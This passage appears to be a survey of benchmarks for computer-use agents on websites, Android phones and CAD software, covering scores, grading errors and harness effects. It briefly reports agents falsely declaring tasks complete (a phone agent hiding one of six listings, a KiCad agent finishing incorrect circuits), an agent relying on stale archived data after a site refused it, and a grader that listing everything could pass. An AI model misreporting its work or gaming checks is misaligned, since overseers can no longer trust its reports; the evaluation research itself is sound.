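Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only a command line, from which it could launch browsers, control them with scripts and take screenshots as needed. It completed 60.1% of the Odysseys tasks, against 33.5% for the same model working through the screen. Not all of the gain comes from the interface, because the harness also summarised the agent's history every 20 steps and did not let the agent finish until it had run a final script and passed its own check. A matched experiment on 440 tasks, done both by screen and by command, better isolates the effect of the interface. Lu and colleagues expect agents to keep clicking and typing as a fallback when a site is unstable or code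 cannot reach it.

Access to a page's code doesn't prevent aimless browsing. In Gan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 received simplified page code and chose elements by number, but its most common failure was scrolling up and down without learning anything new, which accounted for 32 of the 102 failures in its best setting.

### Web benchmarks in late 2026

Steel, a company that supplies browsers for AI agents, collects published results in its *Browser Agent Leaderboards*. The table gives the leading scores from these leaderboards as of November 2026, except for Odysseys, where it gives Opus 4.6's result with a limit of 200 steps.

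| Benchmark | Tasks | Where they run | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 643 | 15 live sites | 99.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 136 live sites | 97.0% |
| Odysseys | 200 | Live web | 76.5% |
| WebArena | 812 | Self-hosted copies | 74.3% |
| ClawBench | 153 | 144 live platforms | 33.3% |

The WebVoyager benchmark is nearly saturated. The first agent tested on it completed 59.1% of the tasks. Small differences between top scores mean little, partly because systems were not all tested on the same tasks. Some tasks name dates that have since passed. *RMSWeb* (2026) kept 588 of the 643 tasks, while *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) removed about 48 and gave about 50 others new dates. Scores also depend on the grader. Steel lists the agent Notte at 86.2% by its maker's count, but at 79.0% when graded by a language model.

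Online-Mind2Web, the live successor to Mind2Web, is in a similar position. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it used Mind2Web to advertise the model's speed, saying that tasks finished 1.9 times faster than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Running private copies of websites makes WebArena more stable, but not perfectly so. *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 of WebArena's 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia they depend on could no longer be downloaded. WebArena scores also depend heavily on the harness. The leading system uses DeepSeek v3.2, while GPT-5.5 scored at most 30.9% on the subset under Gan and colleagues' limits of 15 and 25 steps.

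ClawBench includes purchases, appointments and job applications, which the other live benchmarks mostly avoid. Its score is low partly because of which models people have tested, since the leader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was an old model by November.

Odysseys shows most clearly how much the step limit matters. With 100 steps, Opus 4.6 completed 97.8% of the easy tasks, 71.7% of the medium ones and 11.0% of the hard ones, or 44.5% overall. With 200 steps it reached 76.5%, so many of its failures at 100 steps were due to the limit. The extra steps did not help a weaker model, Qwen-3.5-9B, which completed one of 76 hard tasks within 100 steps and no others by step 200. On the same tasks, Opus went from about 10% to 64.5%. UI-Venus-2, a 27-billion-parameter model built for interfaces, has since scored 66.3%, but its report compares this score with Opus 4.6's result at 100 steps.

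Extra steps cost money and patience. A 100-step Opus run takes about half an hour and $2.50. Jang and colleagues therefore also measure efficiency. For *N* tasks, where *s_i* is the partial score on task *i* and *n_i* the number of steps,

efficiency = (1/*N*) Σ *s_i* / *n_i*

GPT-5.4 scores 1.15%. Opus 4.6 scores 1.06%, which is what a perfect run of 94 steps would earn. The measure favours models that issue several actions per step, and GPT-5.4 averaged about two actions per step while Opus always issued one.

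When Opus failed even with 200 steps, it had most often gathered the information but never produced the document. Asked to plan a birthday weekend in New York, it spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates and filtering baseball games, and never wrote the plan. The agents also stalled on tasks with many parallel parts, such as planning a tour of all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, where both Opus and GPT-5.4 got stuck collecting schedules.

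### Why web tasks are hard to score

On a desktop, a program can check the agent's work by opening the saved file. On a live website, the result may be in the company's database, which the benchmark can't read, and the right answer may change from one day to the next. Even when the answer stays the same, it can be worded in many ways.

WebArena controls its own sites, so it can check the text of an answer, the address of the final page, or the state of a page after the agent has acted. It checks text by exact matching, by searching for required words, or by having a language model judge whether the answer means the same as the expected one. Scripted checks like these are precise, but *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of 420 tasks that cross several sites, notes that the work of writing them grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The evaluation of Surfer 2, an agent system, replaced WebArena's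 string matching with a majority vote of five language-model judges.

Odysseys breaks each task into about six requirements and has a language model judge each one separately. On 120 Opus runs, this method agreed with human verdicts on whole tasks 92.6% of the time. A judge that gave one verdict per run, as in Online-Mind2Web, agreed 75.2% of the time.

### An audit of 150 recorded failures

Dong and colleagues examined existing agent runs to see how often they had been wrongly marked as failures. They took 93 runs marked as failures from AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of web-agent runs, and another 57 from three agents' results on OSWorld-Verified. They shuffled the runs and drew from each agent in turn, or from each application for OSWorld-Verified, so that none would dominate. They used eight more runs to calibrate the labelling rules and left those out of the results.

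GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet separately labelled all 150 runs using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. They decided whether the agent had really failed, the checker had rejected a valid result, the task was broken, or the evidence was unclear. Two groups of people then labelled the 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus 30 on which they had agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. The human labels were final for these 104 runs, with disputes decided by majority vote. The other 46 kept the models' shared label.

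| Benchmark | Failures audited | Valid result rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 10.4% to 22.0%. The web benchmarks together had 13 wrong verdicts in 93, or 14.0%, so they did no worse than the desktop one. The causes differed, though. WebArena matched answers too strictly, and its checker failed an agent that had correctly listed the five posts recommending a single book. AssistantBench asks questions about the open web, and its errors came from changes there. In one restaurant search, the agent got an error on DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, on Google.

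WorkArena consists of office tasks in ServiceNow, a business platform. Its checks read specific records and fields, which probably leaves little room for a valid answer in an unexpected form. But the samples are small. Finding no errors in 24 WorkArena runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and WebArena's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 42%. In a larger review, Gan and colleagues checked the 468 recorded failures from four GPT-5.5 settings and found that 47, or 10%, were real successes, which suggests a rate near the lower end of that range.

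Dong and colleagues looked for the earliest decisive mistake in each of the 122 real failures. Verification and feedback problems accounted for 39.3% and planning for 35.2%. Faulty execution, including clicks on the wrong element, accounted for 13.9%, and the rest were ambiguous or fitted none of these groups. The most common mistake, repeating an action that had no effect, explained 36 failures. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". Choosing the wrong place on the screen explained only nine failures.

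The verdicts are more reliable than the causes assigned to failures. The two models agreed on 92.7% of verdicts, but only moderately on why an agent had failed. People and models agreed poorly on the 104 reviewed runs, which include every run on which the models disagreed. The share of wrong verdicts on those runs ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on who did the labelling. Still, Gan and colleagues' review of a newer model suggests similar causes. GPT-5.5 failed most often by scrolling in circles, followed by leaving exploration unfinished and answering too early.

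### Failures that count as successes

Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so their audit could not detect false passes, where a benchmark credits a task that the agent did not complete. How much this matters depends on the score. Let *s* be the recorded success rate, *n* the share of recorded failures that were really successes, and *f* the share of recorded successes that were really failures. Leaving broken tasks aside,

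true success rate = *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*n*

In the audit, *n* was 10.7%. For an agent with a recorded score of 30%, correcting the runs wrongly marked as failures adds 7.5 points, close to the average of 7.1 that Gan and colleagues found. A quarter of the agent's passes would have to be false to cancel this gain. At a recorded score of 95%, the correction adds only half a point, which would be cancelled if 0.6% of passes were false. False passes therefore matter more than false failures on benchmarks as close to saturation as WebVoyager.

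Automated graders appear to pass some failed attempts. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) warns that an agent can pass WebArena's check for required words by listing everything on the site. On Odysseys, human annotators rejected about one in ten of the tasks that the judge had passed. The judge also wrongly failed a few, and correcting for both errors would lower Opus 4.6's score from 44.5% to roughly 41%.

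In another Odysseys task, a user in Fresno asked for a yoga studio's next three classes. The studio's site refused the agent's requests, so Opus 4.6 took the class times from a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The run scored 100%, although the copy dated from June 2024, almost two years earlier.

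## Phones: small screens, touch gestures and tasks across apps

A phone normally shows one app at a time, whereas a desktop can show several side by side. Opening a second app on a phone hides the first. This matters little for setting an alarm, but a lot when a task uses information from one app in another.

Most of the comparable results come from two Android benchmarks. Google researchers released AndroidWorld in 2024, and Alibaba's Tongyi Lab released the harder MobileWorld in December 2025. Both run on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on an ordinary computer.

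### Copying expenses out of a note

One task in *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) resembles a small part of the expense claim. The agent must find the reimbursable transactions in my_expenses.txt, a note in the note-taking app Markor, and log them in Pro Expense, an expense tracker, within 30 steps. If three entries are reimbursable and the agent issues one action per step, a run without mistakes would go roughly like this.

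| Step | Action | What the agent needs but can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open Markor | Nothing |
| 2 | Tap my_expenses.txt | Nothing |
| 3 | Swipe up to read the rest of the note | The entries at the top |
| 4 | Open Pro Expense | The whole note |
| 5 | Tap the button for a new expense | The whole note |
| 6–7 | Fill in the name and the amount | The first entry |
| 8–9 | Swipe along the row of categories and tap one | The entry's category |
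| 10–11 | Fill in the comment and save | Which entries remain |
| 12–25 | Repeat steps 5 to 11 for the other two | The second and third entries |

Reporting that the task is complete takes one more step, which leaves four. Each look back at the note takes at least two steps, one to open Markor and one to return, so the agent can do it at most twice. Without looking back, it has to remember the entries for about 20 steps.

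Whether an agent can carry information from one app to another depends partly on what it keeps from earlier steps. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes GUI-Owl-1.5, a family of specialised GUI models that keeps the latest turns in full, including screenshots, and reduces older turns to a text summary of the actions. If the agent is copying expenses from a note into another app, the screenshot of the note may be gone by the third expense, and the model will have the amount only if it wrote it down.

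Writing things down also helps an agent track its own progress. In *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an agent had to rename every file in the Downloads folder, adding the prefix "bid_" and a number. It renamed several files correctly, then forgot which ones it had done and started renaming them again.

Some questions require information from two apps, such as whether anyone sent a text message during yesterday's meetings. An agent working through the screen must memorise the meeting times from the calendar and then go through the messages. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three screen-based models on nine such cross-app tasks, and none passed more than 11% of them. Gu and colleagues chose tasks that suit typed commands, so the result is weak evidence about phone use in general, but it does show that these models handled the memorising badly.

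### What lies off the screen

AndroidWorld's screen is 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high. Lists run past the bottom, and some controls run past the side. In the Pro Expense app, the expense categories are in a row that scrolls sideways. Rawles and colleagues' agent could log an expense under "Housing", which is visible without scrolling, but it consistently failed with "Food", which is off-screen, because it never found that the row could be swiped.

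Off-screen content also makes it hard to know when a task is finished. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on hiding every listing marked "Sold" in a car-sales app. The agent hid one of the six, missed the five further down the list, and reported success. A second model, acting as a checker, inspected the final screen and accepted the claim. In another run the agent did everything correctly, but the checker rejected its work three times because no single screen could show all six items. The researchers then had the program on the phone record each item it handled and whether it had reached the end of the list. With that record, the agent succeeded in all five runs.

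### Taps, swipes and long presses

An AndroidWorld agent can tap, long-press, type, swipe in four directions, go back, go to the home screen and open an app by name. It can also wait, give an answer and report its status. MobileWorld adds a double tap, a drag and two actions that don't operate on the screen. Neither action set includes right-clicking, hovering or keyboard shortcuts.

Replacing the text of a document takes more steps on a phone than on a desktop. On a desktop, an agent can press Ctrl+A and type. On a phone, it long-presses the text, extends the selection, deletes it and then types. In AndroidWorld's note-editing task, random settings determine whether the agent must add text or replace it, and Rawles and colleagues found that replacing it was harder.

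The same touch gesture can also have different effects. When Rawles and colleagues adapted a set of small web tasks to the phone, they dropped two dragging tasks because dragging scrolled the page and moved the task out of view. Ying and colleagues found that one app ignored presses of 50 milliseconds or longer just after it opened, so their agent's taps last 20 milliseconds. They also keep swipes away from the screen's edges, where Android treats them as navigation gestures.

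Models tend to neglect less common gestures. Alibaba's MAI-UI Team (2026) reports in *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* that models often tap when they should long-press or open an app directly. The team collected extra examples of these errors for training.

### Pop-ups, permissions and private data

Android asks the user before letting an app use the camera, contacts or location. In one AndroidWorld task, the agent must open an app and clear any pop-ups by granting every permission the app requires. That works as a test, but in daily use the decision belongs to the phone's owner, and Ying and colleagues leave permission and installation dialogs to the user.

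Agents face more interruptions on real phones than on emulators. The MAI-UI Team trains and tests its model on more than 100 physical phones with over 150 apps, where pop-ups, CAPTCHAs and network failures can stop a task at any step. The model can ask the user for missing information or for approval of a payment, and can hand control to the user when a CAPTCHA appears.

An agent on a phone also has fewer ways to bypass the screen. On a desktop, an agent can often open a document with a script, but Pro Expense stores expenses in its own database, which other apps ordinarily can't read. Developers can reach Android's command line from a connected computer through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB). In Gu and colleagues' example, deleting one video takes seven steps on the screen or three commands through ADB. But Ying and colleagues point out that an agent installed as an ordinary app doesn't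 have this access.

### How the two benchmarks set up and check tasks

AndroidWorld has 116 tasks across 20 apps. Before each attempt, it loads the task's data and sets the phone's clock to the same moment on 15 October 2023, so "tomorrow" always means the same date. It fills in names, numbers and dates at random, so each task has a practically unlimited number of versions. The step limit for a task is roughly twice the number of steps a person needs.

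After the attempt, a program usually reads the phone's files, settings and app databases through ADB. For the expense task, it looks for the expected rows in Pro Expense's database. An agent can get half credit on some two-part tasks, for example if it writes a note but doesn't text it to the right number.

The random values affect the scores. The same agent completed 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% of the tasks with three different random settings. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) criticises the design because nobody systematically checks that every generated version is feasible, and because the variation covers only the values in the instruction, not the look of the apps or the data already in them.

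MobileWorld has 201 tasks, also across 20 apps. The same agent took an average of 27.8 steps per task, against 14.3 in AndroidWorld, and 62.2% of the tasks involve more than one app, against 9.5%. Kong and colleagues wanted to include messaging, social media and shopping, which usually depend on a company's servers, so they ran open-source substitutes on their own servers, such as Mattermost in place of Slack. A program checks the server's database for 95 tasks and the phone's storage for 74. Success on another 22 depends on whether the agent's answer matches the right one, and the remaining 10 are checked using records that specially modified apps keep of the agent's actions.

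In 45 tasks the agent must ask the user for missing information. The annotators wrote a complete instruction, such as one to email "Hello" to Kevin at a given address, and then removed the address. They made sure it wasn't anywhere on the phone, so the agent has to get it from a simulated user like the one in *OSWorld 2.0*. When an agent had to find the driving distance to Tianjin from the user's home town, it assumed the town was Shanghai instead of asking.

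Kong and colleagues also score how well an agent asks questions. For each question task *i*, *s_i* is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, and *c_i* is the number of questions it asks. *N* is the number of question tasks, and *M* is the number of other tasks on which the agent asked needlessly.

quality = (1 / (*N* + *M*)) Σ *s_i* / *c_i*

A question task counts as zero if the agent asks nothing. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 62.2% of the question tasks but scored only 0.40 for quality, because it asked more than it needed to. Gemini 3 Pro was slightly better than GPT-5 on tasks that need only the screen, but it completed 24.4% of the question tasks and asked an average of 0.36 questions on them. Operating a phone well and knowing when to ask therefore appear to be different abilities.

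Another 40 tasks combine the screen with outside tools, which the agent calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other software. In one recorded run, the agent uses a GitHub tool to fetch the three latest changes to a code repository. It then opens the Mail app, taps Compose, fills in the recipient and subject, enters the list in the body and sends the message. The GitHub tool replaces a long session in the phone's browser, but tools can return too much text. In another run, an agent that needed a few scores from an academic paper received the entire 20,000-token document and failed to find them.

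### Scores in 2026

When AndroidWorld came out, two software engineers completed 80.0% of its tasks in one attempt each, and the best agent completed 30.6%. Most of the engineers' failures came from misreading instructions or small slips, such as a wrong file extension. In MobileWorld's first results, from December 2025, GPT-5 completed 51.7% of tasks with a small separate model for grounding, and the best specialised GUI model completed 20.9% working alone.

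The table starts with GUI-Owl-1.5 in February 2026. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) introduces another specialised model.

| 2026 | System | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | GUI-Owl-1.5 | 71.6% | 46.8% | Xu and colleagues |
| June | GUI-Owl-1.5, tested again | 69.3% | 43.2% | Gu and colleagues |
| June | Claude Opus 4.7, commands only | 71.8% | 51.9% | Gu and colleagues |
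| July | HyMobileAgent | 82.6% | – | *HyMobileAgent* |
| July | Qwen-UI-Agent | – | 82.1% | MAI-UI Team |
| November | Coati with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.5% | – | Ying and colleagues |

The MobileWorld scores from June onwards leave out tasks that require the agent to ask questions or use tools, while Xu and colleagues list their MobileWorld scores among their tool-calling results. The rise from about 47% to 82% is therefore only approximate, but the change in scoring is unlikely to explain most of it.

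AndroidWorld scores vary with the evaluation rules and from trial to trial. Advertised scores for several open-source agents are about 90%. Ying and colleagues ran three of these agents with Gemini 3.8 Flash under the official step limits, giving no credit for direct changes to app databases, and the three scored between 59% and 78%. Coati scored 89.7%, 87.1% and 82.8% in three trials on identical tasks, so a lead of two or three points in a single trial means little.

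Qwen-UI-Agent, a specialist model with 27 billion parameters, beat three general models on MobileWorld: ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro by 8.9 points, GPT-5.6 Sol by 12.0 and Claude Opus 4.8 by 14.6. Its lead was smaller on the MAI-UI Team's own benchmark of more than 400 tasks on real phones, where it scored 92.2% and the general models scored between 84.7% and 88.7%. HyMobileAgent scored only 42.0% on its makers' real-phone benchmark, but the two real-phone benchmarks have different tasks and graders, so these scores don't show which model is better.

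General models' results also depend on how they control the phone. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 56.0% of AndroidWorld tasks in HyMobileAgent's comparison, and 71.8% when Gu and colleagues let it act only through commands. The two setups also differed in other ways, but the model was evidently capable of many of the tasks it failed in the first test. Coati, which uses a general model without further training, has the highest AndroidWorld score in the table.

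### Running the agent on the phone

Most phone agents run on a separate computer, which sends taps through ADB. Coati installs as an Android app, but it sends screenshots to a model in the cloud because of the model's size. At half a byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 gigabytes, which is more than the entire memory of many phones. A model with 4 billion parameters takes up 2 gigabytes.

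Small models fit on a phone but are less reliable. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Scalable Lightweight GUI Agents via Multi-role Orchestration* that these models can do well on single-step tests and then degrade sharply in live use. To address this, the researchers have a 3-billion-parameter model either play several roles in turn or carry out a larger planner's instructions. Xu and colleagues propose a similar division, with small versions of GUI-Owl-1.5 on the device for quick actions and large ones in the cloud for planning.

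Relying on a cloud model slows a phone agent and reduces privacy, because whatever is on the screen goes to the company that runs the model. Coati averages 172 seconds per AndroidWorld task. Ying and colleagues cut the median time on seven everyday tasks from 64 to 39 seconds by giving simple steps to a small, fast model that picks from a list of possible actions. Coati also stores what it learns about an app's menus. In an unfamiliar app, reaching a page four menus deep took a median of 18.5 steps without this memory, and six or seven on later visits with it.

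An agent that runs on the phone also has to share the screen with the apps it operates. Coati shows its progress in a small window over the app, and Android at first treated everything beneath that window as invisible. The accessibility tree shrank from 63 elements to 2, leaving the agent little to read, until Ying and colleagues let touches pass through the window.

Google Play restricts apps that use Android's accessibility service to act on their own, so Ying and colleagues distribute Coati as source code instead.

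### Why phone skills do not carry over to a desktop

A model trained only on phones would rename a file by holding its finger on it until a menu appeared. On a desktop, holding down the left mouse button on a file opens no menu. The usual way to open one is to right-click, which isn't in the phone's list of actions, and adding it to the list doesn't teach the model when to use it.

Resolution causes a second problem. A click that is off by 1% of the screen's width lands 11 pixels from its target on AndroidWorld's phone, where buttons are often more than 100 pixels wide. On a desktop screen 1,920 pixels wide, the same error is 19 pixels, enough to miss a toolbar icon 24 pixels across. On a desktop, the model may also look for a Back button that isn't there or overlook a second window behind the first.

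Rawles and colleagues adapted SeeAct, an agent designed for websites, to Android. It completed 15.5% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, while their own phone agent completed 30.6% using the same model, GPT-4 Turbo. SeeAct struggled with long presses and swipes, but it also recorded its actions without their results, so touch gestures explain only part of the gap.

Training on both kinds of screen largely removes the problem. The MAI-UI Team trains separate phone, desktop and web experts, each with some data from the other areas, and then merges them into one model. Xu and colleagues alternate between platforms during training to reduce interference. The merged Qwen-UI-Agent scores 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified and 82.1% on MobileWorld, so one fairly small model can learn to operate both phones and desktops.

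## CAD software: exact geometry from approximate clicks

Clicking anywhere on a button on a web page or phone does the same thing, but in the drawing area of a CAD program, the exact position of a click can become part of the design and of the object manufactured from it.

### A plate with four holes

One example part is a steel plate 200 mm long, 100 mm wide and 10 mm thick, with a 9 mm hole near each corner for an 8 mm bolt. The centre of each hole is 15 mm from the two nearest edges. In programs such as SolidWorks, Onshape or FreeCAD, a designer typically makes this part in five stages.

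The designer begins with a sketch, a flat drawing on a chosen plane. Here it is a rectangle and four circles, and it can be rough. The rectangle's four corners have two coordinates each, and each circle has two coordinates for its centre and a radius, so the sketch contains 20 numbers. At this point, all of them come from where the mouse was.

The next step is to add constraints, which are rules the shapes must obey. Making the sides horizontal or vertical settles four of the 20 numbers, and fixing one corner to the origin settles two. Requiring the circles to be the same size settles three more, and lining up their centres in two rows and two columns settles four, which leaves seven numbers unsettled.

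The designer types in these seven dimensions: the length, the width, the hole diameter, and the four 15 mm distances from a row or column of holes to the nearest edge. The program then moves the lines and circles to match, so the finished sketch doesn't depend on where the designer clicked.

An extrusion then pulls the flat shape into a solid, and the designer types its thickness, 10 mm.

The last stage is checking. The program can report the part's volume, which should be

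200 × 100 × 10 − 4 × π × 4.5² × 10 ≈ 197,455 mm³

A missing hole would increase the volume by 636 mm³, or about 0.3%, which is easy to spot in the report. A hole in the wrong place leaves the volume unchanged, so the designer also has to measure distances.

### Five pixels are 0.7 millimetres

If the 200 mm plate fills 1,400 pixels of the screen's width, each pixel covers about 0.14 mm, and a click that misses by five pixels puts a hole about 0.7 mm out of place. The same five-pixel error on an ordinary toolbar button would go unnoticed. But an 8 mm bolt in a 9 mm hole has only 0.5 mm of play on each side, so if the bolt screws into a threaded hole in the part underneath, it will no longer go in.

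Zooming in reduces the error. If 20 mm of the plate fills the same 1,400 pixels, a five-pixel error is only 0.07 mm. But the far edge is then off the screen, and each zoom takes the agent extra steps. CAD programs also snap the cursor to nearby corners and midpoints, which gives an exact position if the program picks the right point.

If the agent types a dimension, such as 15, it only has to click accurately enough to select the correct circle and edge. It must still know which lines to relate to each other and which values to enter. Even a small gap between two lines leaves the outline open, so the program can't extrude it into a solid.

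### A model with a history

The saved part is a list of operations with their numbers. CAD programs usually show this list in a panel called the feature tree. If a customer later wants a plate 240 mm long, the designer changes one number and the program rebuilds the part. The right-hand holes move with the right-hand edge because the sketch ties them to it.

Now suppose the designer had instead placed the right-hand holes 170 mm from the left-hand ones. At 200 mm the two versions of the plate are identical, but at 240 mm the right-hand holes in this one are 55 mm from the right edge. A picture of the original part can't show which version it is. Dong and colleagues regard this as a general difficulty of professional software, where an action can look right on screen but change the wrong object or produce something that later work can't build on.

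*BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can edit such parts. The researchers gave each model a program that builds a part and an instruction to change it, then measured how much of the gap between the old shape and the target the model closed. GPT-5.3 closed 86.5% of it on average. When the researchers replaced the written instruction with a picture of the target, every model fell to nearly zero, because a picture shows the shape but not the numbers that define it.

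Few tests check whether a CAD model can be edited properly. Many CAD benchmarks compare only the final shape, often from a STEP file, a standard exchange format that normally stores a part's geometry without its modeling history. A grader can measure every hole in such a file, but it can't check whether the plate would resize properly.

### Learning the clicks from recordings

Onshape runs in a web browser. Its menus are elements in the page's code, but its drawing area is a canvas, and it has no public API for sketching. An agent that sketches there has to click on coordinates.

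*VideoCAD* (Man, Nehme and colleagues, 2025) provides recordings from which a model could learn to do this. The recordings are based on DeepCAD, a public collection of parts that people made in Onshape, including the construction steps. A scripted bot rebuilt the parts in Onshape, drawing curves by pixel position and typing values such as extrusion depths. To look more like a person, it paused briefly between actions, clicked on random points of a surface instead of its centre, and zoomed in on small features.

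The bot finished 44,292 of 71,424 attempts, and most of the others failed because the interface lagged or didn't render properly. After discarding parts that didn't match the originals, the team had 41,005 videos with an average of 186 actions each, compared with 7.3 per task in Mind2Web. Recording 118 days of video took 64 machines less than a week.

VideoCAD has many recordings, but they cover only one program and two operations, sketching and extruding, and the bot never revises its work. *CAD 1000 Hours*, a dataset on Hugging Face, has about 1,022 hours of recorded work in ten applications, almost half of it in AutoCAD. Its 597 workflows average 1.7 hours each, compared with about four minutes for a VideoCAD recording.

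Man and colleagues trained a model called VideoCADFormer to imitate the bot. It takes a picture of the target part, recent screens and its own earlier actions, and predicts the next action, which can be a pointer movement, click, key press, scroll or typed number. They then ran its actions in Onshape for 100 parts that it had not trained on. They counted a part as correct if its Chamfer distance from the original, the average distance from points on one surface to the nearest point on the other, was below 0.02.

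| Length of the bot's recording | VideoCADFormer | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 actions | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| 120 to 200 actions | 33.3% | 96.7% |
| More than 200 actions | 24.1% | 82.8% |
| Average | 37.5% | 88.2% |

The model chose the right type of action 98.1% of the time but the right position or value only 82.4% of the time. Some misses were harmless, because clicking any point on a surface selects it. Others left an outline open or slightly distorted, and a quarter of the model's attempts produced no valid solid.

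The model's low-resolution input probably contributes to these errors. The model receives each 1,600-pixel-wide screen as a grey image 224 pixels wide, so one pixel covers about 1 mm of steel at the scale of the plate above. Man and colleagues suggest training the model with rules about which lines must connect. These rules would do part of what constraints do in a designer's sketch.

VideoCADFormer can also finish a part that someone else has started. The MIT news article *New AI agent learns to use CAD to create 3D objects* (Chu, 2025) presents the system as an aid for designers and for engineers learning the software. That seems a better use than working alone, because many of its mistakes are small and a person can correct them.

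Man and colleagues also tried general models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, as agents in Onshape. They chose the ten parts with the shortest recordings and allowed 200 steps for each, but no model finished any of them. On multiple-choice questions about the videos and parts, the models scored 86% or more at identifying which plane a sketch was on, but all of them did worse than random guessing at predicting the shape an extrusion would produce. These models are from early 2025, so the results are more useful as a baseline than as a guide to what current models can do.

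### General agents in professional software

*ProSoftArena* (2026) tests agents in 13 professional applications on Windows, among them AutoCAD, SolidWorks, Photoshop and the mapping program ArcGIS. The researchers sort the 436 tasks in its January 2026 version by how much planning and knowledge they require. Tasks at the lowest level use a single function of one program and take an expert about 15 seconds. Tasks at the next level are complete pieces of work in one program, such as drawing a standard badminton court in AutoCAD, and take about 83 seconds. Above that are workflows across several programs, which take about eight and a half minutes.

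The best agent completed 24.4% of the second-level tasks. These tasks are short for someone who knows the program, so their length does not explain the failures. The figure pools all 13 applications, though, so it is weak evidence about CAD in particular. No agent completed any of the ten cross-program workflows, but with so few workflows, an agent with a true success rate of 25% would still fail all of them about 6% of the time.

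The errors came from faulty planning, missing knowledge of the field and misreading the screen. The researchers also let agents ask a human expert to carry out a step, but agents rarely did so, even when unsure.

Some of the researchers who audited wrongly scored web and desktop runs have also prepared CADWorld, a benchmark for long CAD tasks that need spatial reasoning and precision. Dong and colleagues cite it as a manuscript and give no scores, but they draw from it the principle that a task should follow the profession's real workflow. They think existing benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent can operate professional software, and almost none test whether the profession would accept the result.

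Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench*, a small test from mid-2026, comes closer to that. Practising electrical engineers wrote 25 tasks for KiCad, a program for designing electronic circuits, and a second engineer checked each one. Unlike mechanical parts, circuit diagrams need exact connections rather than exact positions, so a resistor can sit almost anywhere on the page as long as its wires connect to it. A grading program checks the components, their values and their connections in the saved circuit.

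Claude Sonnet 4.5 did almost all of the runs, with a limit of 150 steps, and completed four of the 25 tasks. All four were changes to a single component in an existing circuit, such as a new value for a capacitor. It completed none of the 16 tasks that required building a circuit from scratch. Sixteen runs reached the step limit before the agent had drawn all the necessary wires. In the other five failed runs, the agent declared an incorrect circuit finished.

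More steps would not have helped much. Snorkel AI gave two of the unfinished runs up to 500 steps, and both failed again. The agent had lost 25 to 70 steps recovering each time it opened KiCad's circuit-board editor instead of its diagram editor. It also clicked only once per turn and zoomed in and out to find off-screen components, although a single key fits the whole drawing to the window.

Snorkel AI counted the causes of error across all the runs. Planning accounted for 40% of the mentions, perception for 22%, inefficient navigation for 19% and gaps in electrical knowledge for 11%. This suggests that the errors came mainly from how the agent worked in the program rather than from what it knew about circuits. These causes are hard to separate, however, because an agent that never gets as far as wiring the circuit has little opportunity to make an electrical mistake.

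When the agent did finish, it tended to check its work by restating what it had meant to do. In one run it reported setting a resistor to 2.80 kilohms, but it had typed "2.80kOhm" where KiCad expects "2.8k", and the value check failed. In another it described a complete current loop through two diodes, but one of them was not connected. Running KiCad's rule checker or reading the saved file would have revealed these errors.

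Sonnet 4.5 was no longer a leading model by mid-2026, so a newer one might well do better.

In a FreeCAD task from *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent had to rebuild a support bracket from an engineering drawing, starting with an empty session. The instruction described the result but named no FreeCAD operations. At step 76, the agent clicked on the program's Python console and began to write a script that built the bracket by adding and subtracting solid shapes, instead of drawing it with clicks. It then compared the result with the drawing and adjusted the diameter of a cylinder and the curve of a wall.

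With the script, the agent didn't have to place things by mouse, but it still had to read exact dimensions from an engineering drawing and turn them into geometry. XLANG Lab attributes the run's score to the difficulty of doing this.

### Sending programs to the CAD application

*ComAct* (Ai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent work through scripts by default. It uses the Component Object Model (COM), Microsoft's standard way for Windows programs to expose their functions to other programs. An application that supports COM presents its contents as objects, such as a document, a sketch or a line, which a script can read and change. In AutoCAD, for example, one command adds a line between two exact points. Microsoft Office, Adobe's programs, SolidWorks and Autodesk's Inventor also support COM, so an agent can use the same approach in all of them.

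The agent writes a Python script, and the harness runs it in the real application and returns a screenshot and any error messages. The agent then revises the script or declares the task done. It uses the screenshot only to check its work, so it never has to find a button.

Ai and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model, ComActor, in three stages:

1. **Writing valid scripts.** Untrained models often invent COM commands that don't exist. ComActor learned from 12,000 examples, drawn from pairs of instructions and scripts that the team had run successfully in the CAD software.
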